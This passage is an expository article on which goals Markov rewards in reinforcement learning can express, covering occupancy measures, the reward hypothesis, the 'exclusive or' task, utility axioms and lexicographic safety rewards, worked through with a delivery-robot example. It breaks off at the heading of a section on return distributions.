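# Expected return and event-based specifications in reinforcement learning: what standard rewards cannot express

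## How standard reinforcement learning states a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Designers state what they want only through these rewards. The agent's standard objective is to maximize the sum of its rewards on average, with later rewards counting somewhat less. This works well for a chess program that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Goals such as "stop at the charger before you go to the office" and "be there by noon" are easy to state in English, but it takes some mathematics to find out whether a reward can express them. An alternative is to state such goals directly as events, which are sets of possible runs whose probabilities the designer wants to be high or low.

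### A robot, a charger and an office

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

For example, a delivery robot could be in one of three states: depot, charger or office. The starting distribution puts it in the depot with probability 1. Its battery is low, so if it chooses to *drive* from the depot, it reaches the office with probability 1/2 and otherwise stalls at the depot. If it chooses to *charge*, it moves to the charger, and from there driving always takes it to the office. In the office it can only *stay*. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.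 The reward is 1 for every step the robot spends in the office and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

A transition here is a state together with the action taken in it, so the robot has four transitions. Some definitions also include the next state, which adds terms to the formulas below but doesn't change their form. The reward is a Markov reward, meaning it assigns a number to the latest transition regardless of what happened before.

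A history is the sequence of states and actions in a run, $h = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, which many papers call a "trajectory". A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions, as in "try driving twice, then charge if the robot is still in the depot". Either kind may be deterministic or choose actions at random with set probabilities. Most of what follows needs only two policies, both stationary and deterministic. Direct always drives from the depot, and Detour charges first.

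The probability of a finite history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities along it. Under Direct, the history in which the robot stalls once and then arrives has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The return of a history is its discounted sum of rewards, and the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is the average return over the runs that the policy produces:

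$$G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(h)].$$

Detour always arrives at step 2, so its return is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$. Direct arrives at step $k$ with probability $1/2^k$, and averaging over $k$ gives a return of about 8.18. The standard objective therefore ranks Direct slightly higher. Both policies take two steps on average to reach the office, so Direct scores higher only because of discounting, under which arriving a step early raises the return more than arriving a step late lowers it.

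### Events and their probabilities

An event is a set of histories, and it occurs when the run belongs to the set. Three kinds will come up often:

- entering a set of states $X$: the histories with $s_t \in X$ for some $t$;
- entering $X$ by a deadline $T$: the histories with $s_t \in X$ for some $t \le T$;
- visiting $A$ before $B$: the histories with $s_t \in A$ for some $t$ and no state of $B$ up to that point.

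When any of these events occurs, we can confirm it after seeing only a finite beginning of the run. This isn't possible for some other events, such as the robot never entering $X$, because the robot could still enter $X$ later.

Direct and Detour both enter the office with probability 1. (Under Direct the robot could stall forever, but that history has probability zero.) With a deadline of two steps, Direct succeeds with probability 3/4 and Detour with probability 1. A designer who cares about the deadline therefore prefers Detour, even though the expected return just computed is higher for Direct. Detour also always visits the charger before the office, which Direct never does.

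Probabilities and expected returns are nevertheless the same sort of quantity. Let $\mathbf{1}_E(h)$ be 1 if the history $h$ belongs to the event $E$, and 0 if it does not. Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{1}_E] = 1 \cdot P_\pi(E) + 0 \cdot (1 - P_\pi(E)) = P_\pi(E).$$

The expected return and the probability of an event $E$ are both averages of a number assigned to each run. A return is a sum of terms that each depend on a single transition, but the indicator $\mathbf{1}_E$ need not be such a sum. Li and Czarnecki's event formalism, which a later section covers, is built from event probabilities.

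### Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure

The return adds up rewards in order of time. One can also sort them by transition, counting how often each transition occurs and then multiplying by its reward. The count that makes this work is the occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times that a policy makes each transition:

$$m_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

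The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a).$$

The last step swaps the order of summation, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is less than 1. Skalse and Abate describe the result as a decomposition into two stages. The first stage turns a policy into a list of numbers, one for each transition. This mapping may be complicated, and it depends on the environment's dynamics but not on the reward. The second stage is linear, since it multiplies each number by the reward for that transition and adds the results.

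Under Direct, the robot is still in the depot at step $t$ with probability $0.5^t$, so the list entry for driving from the depot is $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots = 1/0.55$, or about 1.82. Exactly one transition happens at each step, so the entries must sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, and the remaining 8.18 is for the office. Under Detour, the robot charges at step 0, drives from the charger at step 1, and stays in the office from then on.

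| Policy | Depot, drive | Depot, charge | Charger, drive | Office, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 8.18 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

With a reward of 1 for staying in the office, the last column is the expected return, and it matches the earlier calculation. The same table can be used to find the expected return for other rewards. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 for each attempt to drive from the depot, Direct's expected return falls to 8.18 − 1.82 = 6.36, while Detour's remains 8.1. Detour now ranks above Direct, as it does under the deadline.

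Linearity also means that a Markov reward cannot distinguish between policies with the same occupancy measure. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between Direct and Detour, then sticks to its choice. The occupancy measure of this policy is the average of the two rows, about 0.91, 0.5, 0.45 and 8.14. A second robot has no memory, and each time it is in the depot it drives with probability 20/31 and otherwise charges. Its occupancy measure is the same, so every Markov reward gives the two policies the same expected return. Yet the first robot visits the charger before the office with probability 1/2, and the second with probability 11/21, about 0.52. The second gets to the charger slightly more often but on average later, and discounting makes the two effects cancel. Therefore, no Markov reward on these states with this discount factor can rank all policies by the probability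 of that event if history-dependent policies are included. If only stationary policies are compared, a reward of 1 for charging ranks them correctly.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated the assumption behind all this, now known as the reward hypothesis. "All of what we mean by goals and purposes", he wrote, "can be well thought of as" maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the hypothesis to Sutton, while Bowling and colleagues credit Sutton and Michael Littman jointly in the slides for their talk. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* credit it to Sutton in 2004 and Littman in 2017.

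Bowling and colleagues consider the reward hypothesis alongside John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues against the hypothesis, and the next section discusses which preferences an expected sum of rewards can represent.

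The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and a goal may fit some of them but not others. First, the reward is a scalar. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use; with a scalar reward, its designer must combine all three into one number at every step. Second, rewards add up over time. If the reward is Markov, a step in the office contributes the same amount whether or not the robot has been to the charger, apart from the discounting of later rewards. Third, the agent's objective is the average return over chance outcomes, so a fair coin toss between a return of 0 and a return of 10 counts the same as a certain return of 5.

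The second commitment limits which goals can be expressed only because the reward is Markov. If the reward could depend on the whole history, it could equal, at each step, the change that step made to the value of the history so far, and these rewards could add up to any valuation of finite histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give three reasons for studying Markov rewards anyway. First, economists, biologists and psychologists also treat reward as a proxy for immediate worth. Second, the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards defined on them may be unreasonable to learn from. Third, Markov rewards are what the field uses.

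Sutton's sentence does not mention discounting. Bowling and colleagues let the discount take any value from 0 to 1 at each transition, so that their account also covers total and average rewards. Sutton's sentence also leaves unclear who computes the "received" signal. The agent might compute it from its own observations, or a designer who observes more than the agent might supply it.

### What it takes to express a task

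The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* restate the hypothesis as a testable claim that, for any task and any environment, some reward function realises the task in that environment. Whether this is true depends on what a task is and what counts as realising one. Abel and colleagues separate these two questions with a story about Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward. Alice first decides what she wants, in any terms she likes, and then looks for a reward that will get Bob to do it. Her task can take at least three forms.

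A designer may want one particular policy, in which case a reward expresses the task if it makes that policy optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Such a reward is easy to construct for a stationary deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate assign a reward of 0 to the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 to every other action. The desired policy then has an expected return of 0, which no policy can exceed, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a negative expected return. For example, giving the robot a reward of −1 for charging makes the Direct policy optimal.

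Alice cannot always make her policy the only optimal one. Two policies that differ only in a state neither ever enters produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues use a two-state example of this kind, taken from Abel's paper, to show that no reward can separate them. This limitation seems minor, since the difference never shows in behaviour. A more serious objection is that the recipe requires Alice to know the right action in every state before learning starts. Bowling and colleagues object to behavioural definitions of goals on similar grounds, because such definitions leave little to compute beyond executing the policy that defines the goal.

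Alice may instead divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues distinguish two standards for a reward function that expresses this division. The stricter standard requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. The looser one lets acceptable policies differ in expected return, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. They prove that some divisions can meet the looser standard but not the stricter one.

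In the most demanding version, the task is an ordering of policies from worse to better, and a reward expresses it only if expected return puts them in the same order. Abel and colleagues allow partial orderings, which can leave some pairs of policies uncompared, and consider only deterministic stationary policies. They also consider tasks that rank histories of a fixed length. Skalse and Abate order all stationary policies, including stochastic ones.

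They prefer this version because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem. The policy it finds instead depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies, and a reward with the right optimum may still rank these badly.

Abel and colleagues discuss a grid world in which a reward can make the right policy optimal and still rank other policies wrongly. The grid has twelve cells, including a wall, a goal and a fire, and the run ends at the goal or in the fire. Alice wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, and she would much rather it sat still at the start than walked into the fire. Naming the optimal policy does not record this second preference. Suppose she gives a reward of 0 for the optimal policy's action and −1 for any other. An agent that sits still receives −1 at every step forever, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a return of −10.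 An agent that walks straight into the fire receives −1 for only a few wrong moves before the run ends, so its return is higher than that of the agent that sits still.

The third standard, which requires a reward to reproduce the whole ordering of policies, is strict. A reward fails it by misordering a single pair of policies, even a pair that no training run would ever produce. A proof that no reward meets this standard for a task therefore does not show that every reward for the task would do harm in practice. A reward that reproduces the whole ordering also makes the best policies optimal, if there are any, which is all the first standard requires. However, a reward that makes the best policies optimal may get everything else wrong. A task that no reward can express under the first standard therefore cannot be expressed under the third, but many tasks that fail the third standard pass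 the first.

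## Which preferences an expected sum of rewards can represent

When a reward ranks policies wrongly, choosing different numbers may not fix it, because for some tasks no Markov reward works. Abel and colleagues proved this for all three kinds of task they studied: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies, and orderings of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, there is at least one environment (an MDP without its reward) with a task that no Markov reward can express.

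Some environments have no such task, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. In an environment with only one state, a deterministic stationary policy is just a choice of one action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho (2026) therefore overstate the theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* when they write informally that, for any finite environment, some set of acceptable policies has no Markov reward that expresses it.

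### The "exclusive or" task

Abel and colleagues' proof uses a task that resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". Picture a robot that alternates between two corridors whatever it does. In each corridor it can keep left ($a$) or right ($b$), so it has four deterministic stationary policies, $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, where the first letter is its action in corridor 1. The designer wants it to keep to the same side in both corridors and doesn't mind which side, so $aa$ and $bb$ are acceptable. (Abel and colleagues accept $ab$ and $ba$ instead, which only swaps the labels in one corridor.)

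The robot's actions don't affect which corridor it is in. Every policy therefore has the same discounted number of visits to corridor 1, $d_1$, and to corridor 2, $d_2$. The expected return of $ab$, for instance, is $d_1R(1,a) + d_2R(2,b)$. Adding the returns of the two matching policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the returns of the two mismatching ones:

$$J(aa)+J(bb) = d_1[R(1,a)+R(1,b)] + d_2[R(2,a)+R(2,b)] = J(ab)+J(ba).$$

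If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatching ones, the sum on the left would be larger than the sum on the right. The sums are equal, so no Markov reward can separate the two pairs. The same argument, applied to the returns of two-step histories, shows that some orderings of histories can't be represented either. Orderings of policies need no separate proof, because a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies is already an ordering with two ranks.

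This equation is also why some divisions meet the looser standard from the previous section but not the stricter one. Suppose every policy except $bb$ is acceptable. Under the stricter standard, the three acceptable policies must have the same return $v$, so the equation gives $bb$ a return of $v + v - v = v$ too. A reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right meets the looser standard, because it gives returns of $d_1+d_2$, $d_1$, $d_2$ and 0, with $bb$ last.

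Abel and colleagues add that the task stays inexpressible whatever the discount factor and however the actions move the robot. This follows from the policy improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that is at least as good from every state. Changing one action turns a matching policy into a mismatching one, so if both matching policies are better than both mismatching ones, each matching policy must already be optimal from every state. Both actions are then optimal in both corridors, which makes the mismatching policies optimal too. The same reasoning applies to another of their examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A single changed action breaks the pattern, so a reward that favoured the four acceptable policies would have to make every direction optimal in every cell.

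### Computing a reward, or showing that none exists

Given an environment and a task, a computer can find out whether a suitable Markov reward exists. In a known environment, each policy's occupancy measure is fixed and only the rewards are unknown, so the demand that $\pi$ score higher than $\pi'$ becomes a linear inequality:

$$\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,[m_\pi(s,a) - m_{\pi'}(s,a)] \ge \varepsilon.$$

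Abel and colleagues write one inequality for each pair that the task ranks, then use linear programming to look for rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. Any rewards that make $\varepsilon$ positive express the task, and if there are none, no Markov reward can express it.

To make every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, a reward only needs to make every acceptable policy better than every neighbour, meaning an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and this condition ensures that the optimal policy is acceptable. The last unacceptable policy on that path is therefore a neighbour, so it is worse than every acceptable policy. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is also worse than every acceptable policy. With four states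 and three actions, there are 81 deterministic stationary policies. If two are acceptable, at most 16 of the 79 unacceptable policies are neighbours.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the task, but an ordering of all policies can be very large because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The method also requires that rewards can take any value. If rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function expresses a given policy ordering is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

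To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran their test in small environments. The default environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. Some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and clearly more were inexpressible under the stricter standard than under the looser one. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It also fell as those policies became less alike, which fits the proof above. Few designers would want a random set of policies, so the experiment does not measure how often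 they would encounter inexpressible tasks.

A second experiment returned to the grid world with the goal and the fire. Each move now slipped sideways with probability 0.35, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not end in it and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated the training 50 times. With a reward computed from the two acceptable policies, the agent quickly learned to act like one of them. With the usual reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues do not conclude that their reward is better, since the two rewards express different objectives. The comparison also favoured the computed reward, which already contained the answer because the designer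 had to name the right policies first.

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose an agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and the task is to choose $a$ in room 1 and $b$ in room 2. In the first environment, $a$ keeps the agent where it is and $b$ moves it to the other room, so the correct policy ends up staying in room 1. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped, so the same policy ends up staying in room 2. A reward that depends only on the state would have to be higher in room 1 for the first environment and higher in room 2 for the second, so no such reward works in both. A reward that also depends on the action would solve this example, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for those rewards. They conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will face.

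### Preferences over lotteries of histories

A designer can state a goal without reference to any environment by ranking histories instead of policies. Because outcomes are uncertain, Bowling and colleagues have the designer rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. A policy in an environment produces one lottery for each length of run. The designer counts policy $\pi_1$ as at least as good as policy $\pi_2$ if she finds the lottery from $\pi_1$ at least as good as the one from $\pi_2$ at every length from some point onwards.

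In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries amount to maximising an average. Write $L \succsim M$ if $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $L \sim M$ if they are equally good. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ is the lottery that runs $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. The four axioms apply to all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$:

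- Completeness: $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $L \succsim M$ if and only if $pL+(1-p)N \succsim pM+(1-p)N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, some $p$ from 0 to 1 makes $pL+(1-p)N \sim M$.

A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$, one number for each history, such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. To construct $u$, suppose there is a best history and a worst one, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of any other history is the probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between that history and a gamble that yields the best history with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Such a $p$ exists by continuity. By independence, she can replace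 each history in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which leaves a single overall probability of the best history, equal to the lottery's average utility.

The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, so a utility of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and the preferences behind them to its meaning, so two reward functions with different numbers but the same ordering have the same meaning. They also point out that combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Suppose one rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging their two best paths could send a rat straight to the big cheese without either of the small ones. To get all three, the rat must combine the goals first and then work out a path.

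### The condition that makes a reward Markov

The four axioms allow the utility of a history to be unrelated to the utilities of its parts. As the previous section noted, a reward that depends on the whole history can reproduce any such utility, while a Markov reward cannot. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $x \cdot L$ be the lottery that begins with the transition $x$ and continues with $L$. The axiom requires, for every transition $x$ and all lotteries $L$ and $M$,

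$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot L)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}M \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot M)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}L,$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on $x$. Its meaning is easier to see in terms of utilities. Multiplying by $1+\gamma(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$u(x\cdot L)-u(x\cdot M)=\gamma(x)\,[u(L)-u(M)].$$

Putting the same transition $x$ in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference in their values by a factor $\gamma(x)$ that is the same for every pair of lotteries. If $\gamma(x)=1$, a designer facing a fair coin toss between two histories does not care which of them has $x$ added at the front.

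The Markov reward follows in one step. Let $M$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and define $r(x)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $x$ alone. Then

$$u(x\cdot L)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(L).$$

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all earlier transitions. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies all five axioms, so a preference over lotteries satisfies them exactly when it can be represented by a Markov reward and a discount that may vary between transitions. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

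Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds these numbers using only short histories, so the designer does not have to rank every history. The utility of $x$ alone is its reward, $r(x)$. A history in which $x$ happens twice has utility $(1+\gamma(x))\,r(x)$, so the designer can calculate the discount $\gamma(x)$ by comparing the two. If $r(x)=0$, both utilities are 0, and a different continuation has to replace the second $x$.

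The linear program in the previous subsection checks a task in one environment, whereas a reward built from these axioms works in every environment with the same transitions. A preference that violates an axiom may still agree with some reward in a particular environment. For example, deadlines violate the fifth axiom, as shown below, but in the delivery robot's environment a penalty for driving from the depot ranked Detour above Direct, as the deadline does.

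Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar result from a simpler condition, memorylessness. It says that the designer's preference between two lotteries starting in the same state must not depend on the history that led to that state. Added to the four axioms, this gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier $m(x)$ on everything that follows. The multiplier may exceed 1, in which case the transition increases the weight of all later rewards. Some risk-averse utilities of total reward have this form. To obtain a plain sum, they need a stronger condition, additivity, which allows the designer to optimise one part of a history while ignoring the parts already fixed. Their strongest condition, path-obliviousness, suits goals such as winning at chess, where only the final state matters, but not gymnastics, where judges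 score the whole performance.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+m(x)u(h)$, with $m(x)>0$ |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)u(h)$, with $0\le\gamma(x)\le 1$ |
| Additivity | $u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+u(h)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | $u(h)=\phi(\text{last state})-\phi(\text{first state})$ |

Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference are equivalent if the discount is allowed to exceed 1. Their proof assumes a positive discount. A discount of 0 makes all continuations equally good, which the original form of memorylessness rules out.

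Both papers build on *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which argues that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. Pitis adds three axioms to the original four (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count two axioms and an assumption) and derives a discount that depends on the state and action. The main difference is that Pitis has the designer rank pairs of a state and a policy, which form a large continuous space, while in the later papers the designer ranks lotteries over finite histories.

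Rewards with a discount that varies by transition can express some events that rewards with a fixed discount cannot. In the previous section, no Markov reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ could rank all policies by the probability of visiting the charger before the office. Now let the transition from the charger have reward 1 and discount 0, staying in the office have reward 0 and discount 0, and both transitions from the depot have reward 0 and discount 1. A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the charger first, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is therefore the probability of reaching the charger first, so the robot with probability 11/21 correctly ranks above the one with probability 1/2.

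### Goals that break an axiom

Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. Their reply doesn't help anyone who infers a reward from people's behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that such a reward may be inadequate unless the preferences behind it satisfy the axioms.

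#### Completeness

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can either bring medicines sooner to one ward or make less noise at night in another, and the designer cannot say which is better. If she found the two options equally good, bringing the medicines another ten seconds sooner would make her prefer the faster delivery. But she may find the comparison just as hard after this improvement, which would suggest that the options are incomparable to her. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists such cases among the limitations of the reward hypothesis, because a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options or values without a common measure.

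One argument for completeness is that the robot has to do something, so training will fill any gap the designer leaves in her ranking. But filling a gap in order to act does not mean the designer had a preference all along, and in 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness. Abel and colleagues' standard for partial orderings also allows such gaps. A reward must respect the comparisons the designer makes, but it may rank the other pairs in any way. An incomplete preference can therefore still lead to a usable reward, but that reward will include judgements the designer never made.

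#### Transitivity

A designer of an autonomous taxi might prefer whichever trip does better on at least two of three criteria: safety, punctuality and energy use. This rule can go round in a circle:

| Trip | Safety | Punctuality | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | best | middle | worst |
| $M$ | worst | best | middle |
| $N$ | middle | worst | best |

$M$ beats $L$ on punctuality and energy, $L$ beats $N$ on safety and punctuality, and $N$ beats $M$ on safety and energy. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve such cycles. When all three trips are available, each loses to another, so the taxi can't use the rule to choose one. One could still defend the rule as a fair way to compare any two trips, and committees do vote this way. But of the five axioms, the one that forbids such cycles seems the hardest to give up.

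#### Independence

Goals that limit the probability of an event violate independence. Suppose the designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the robot stalls with probability at most 0.1. Plan $L$ makes one delivery and never stalls. Plan $M$ makes three deliveries but stalls with probability 0.2, so she prefers $L$. Now suppose the robot flips a fair coin to choose between carrying out its plan and staying at the depot all day, with no deliveries and no stalls. With the coin flip, $M$ stalls with probability 0.1, which is within the limit, and makes 1.5 deliveries on average, compared with 0.5 for $L$. She now prefers $M$, although both plans were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

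Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for independence by imagining that someone has tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. If the robot will stay at the depot, the choice of plan doesn't matter, and if it will work, the designer prefers $L$. So it seems odd to choose $M$. She would also want to abandon $M$ as soon as she learned that the robot would work. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues propose a further axiom against such reversals. Under this axiom, preferences between two ways of continuing a history should not depend on whether that history is certain or merely possible.

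A designer can reply that her limit applies to the overall rate of stalls. If the building's manager tolerates a stall on one day in ten, days at the depot allow for riskier days, and the designer has good reason to stick to $M$ after the coin lands. This reply is convincing if the limit is a quota on stalls, but less so if each stall harms someone who gains nothing from the quiet days. Either way, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that a single reward cannot in general replace such constraints.

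#### Temporal γ-indifference

The "exclusive or" task violates the fifth axiom. Let $L$ and $M$ be the one-step histories in which the robot keeps left and right, respectively, in corridor 2. If the robot kept left in corridor 1, the designer prefers $L$ as the continuation, so by the axiom $L$ must have higher utility than $M$ on its own. If it kept right in corridor 1, she prefers $M$, so $M$ must have higher utility than $L$, which is a contradiction. Bowling and colleagues use only one of the two first actions in their version of this argument, but a positive discount can satisfy the axiom for either one alone, so both are needed for the contradiction.

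An expected sum of rewards cannot represent a deadline either, for a similar reason. If the robot must reach the office by step 2, then arriving at step 1 and arriving at step 2 are equally good. If the same stalled attempt is added before each, the arrivals move to steps 2 and 3, and only the first is on time. The sum cannot represent this new preference, because adding the same step to both only multiplies the difference in their values by the discount, and that difference was zero.

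Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. In a Markov environment, the current state contains everything needed to predict the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also be enough to compare possible futures. But a state can be enough to predict what happens next without including what the designer cares about. The robot's location is enough to predict where it will go, but whether it is late also depends on the time, and a designer can rationally want it to be on time.

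Adding a clock to the robot's state lets an expected sum of rewards represent the deadline, and adding a record of its last action does the same for the corridor task. Bowling and colleagues allow for such records when the designer observes more than the agent does. The fifth axiom is partly a condition on how the designer describes the state, since a preference that violates it under one description may satisfy it under a richer one.

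### Goals with absolute priority

Continuity fails when one concern takes absolute priority over another. Suppose a designer prefers a delivery to no delivery, and no delivery to an injury, but will not accept any added probability of injury for the sake of deliveries. Continuity requires some mixture of delivery and injury to be exactly as good as no delivery. For her, a guaranteed delivery is better than no delivery, and every mixture with a positive probability of injury is worse, so no mixture is equally good. The limit on stalls also violates continuity, because a plan becomes unacceptable as soon as it exceeds the limit.

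One could object that such a designer does not act on her principle. Any robot that moves has some chance of hurting someone, so she would have to keep it switched off if that were the safest option. She would also have to give up a thousand deliveries to reduce the probability of an injury from one in a million to 0.9999 in a million. Most people accept slightly more risk in exchange for some benefit every day. The opposite view is that no benefit should justify making some outcomes more likely, and that a rule which allows such trades in principle will eventually permit one that the designer finds unacceptable.

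Those who take this second view can still use a form of expected utility. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, without continuity, the utility of a history becomes a list of numbers instead of a single number. The designer averages these lists over each lottery and compares the averages lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the first entry that differs decides. No single number can reproduce this ordering when more than one entry is needed. If there are finitely many outcomes, a finite list is enough.

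Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which it has exactly two entries. They suppose that there is an unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive probability of it is worse than every safe lottery. They also assume that completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, that continuity holds among the safe ones, and that the designer prefers some safe outcomes to others. Then each safe outcome has utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. Averaged over a lottery, the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The designer therefore chooses the safest lottery, and uses the expected value of $u'$ to decide between lotteries that are equally safe.

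With a version of memorylessness that allows for terminal transitions, this becomes a rule for assigning rewards step by step. For a transition $x$ that is safe and does not end the run,

$$u_1(x\cdot h)=u_1(h), \qquad u_2(x\cdot h)=(1+u_1(h))\,r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u_2(h).$$

The first entry passes through unchanged and undiscounted, so a late accident counts as much as an early one. The factor $1+u_1(h)$ is 1 if the rest of the history is safe and 0 otherwise. An accident therefore cancels all the ordinary rewards the robot collected before it. Separate sums of rewards for safety and for deliveries would not have this effect.

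Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that an MDP with lexicographic rewards, like an ordinary MDP, has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided every entry of the utility has a discount below 1. Problems with constraints lack this guarantee, since their best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which constraints violate and lexicographic preferences satisfy. The safety entry in the rule above has a discount of exactly 1, so the theorem does not directly cover their own two-entry reward.

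They acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A large penalty can then produce the same ranking. Suppose that an injury ends the run, and that among the robot's deterministic stationary policies the smallest nonzero difference in injury probability is 0.001, while expected delivery returns differ by at most 50. An undiscounted penalty of more than 50,000 per injury then outweighs any gain in deliveries and ranks these policies exactly as the lexicographic rule does. If the robot may also choose actions at random, the differences in injury probability can be arbitrarily small, and no finite penalty ranks every pair of policies correctly. There is also no single finite penalty that works for all environments.

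## Objectives about the distribution of returns

The expected return is an average, so it does not capture how returns vary from run to run. In the delivery robot's environment, Detour has a return of 8.1 in every run. Direct has a return of 9 in half of its runs, 8.1 in a quarter, 7.29 in an eighth, and so on. Direct has the slightly higher average, but a designer who dislikes bad runs may still prefer Detour. The designer can state that preference in several ways using the distribution of the return $G$.

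### Five ways to judge a distribution

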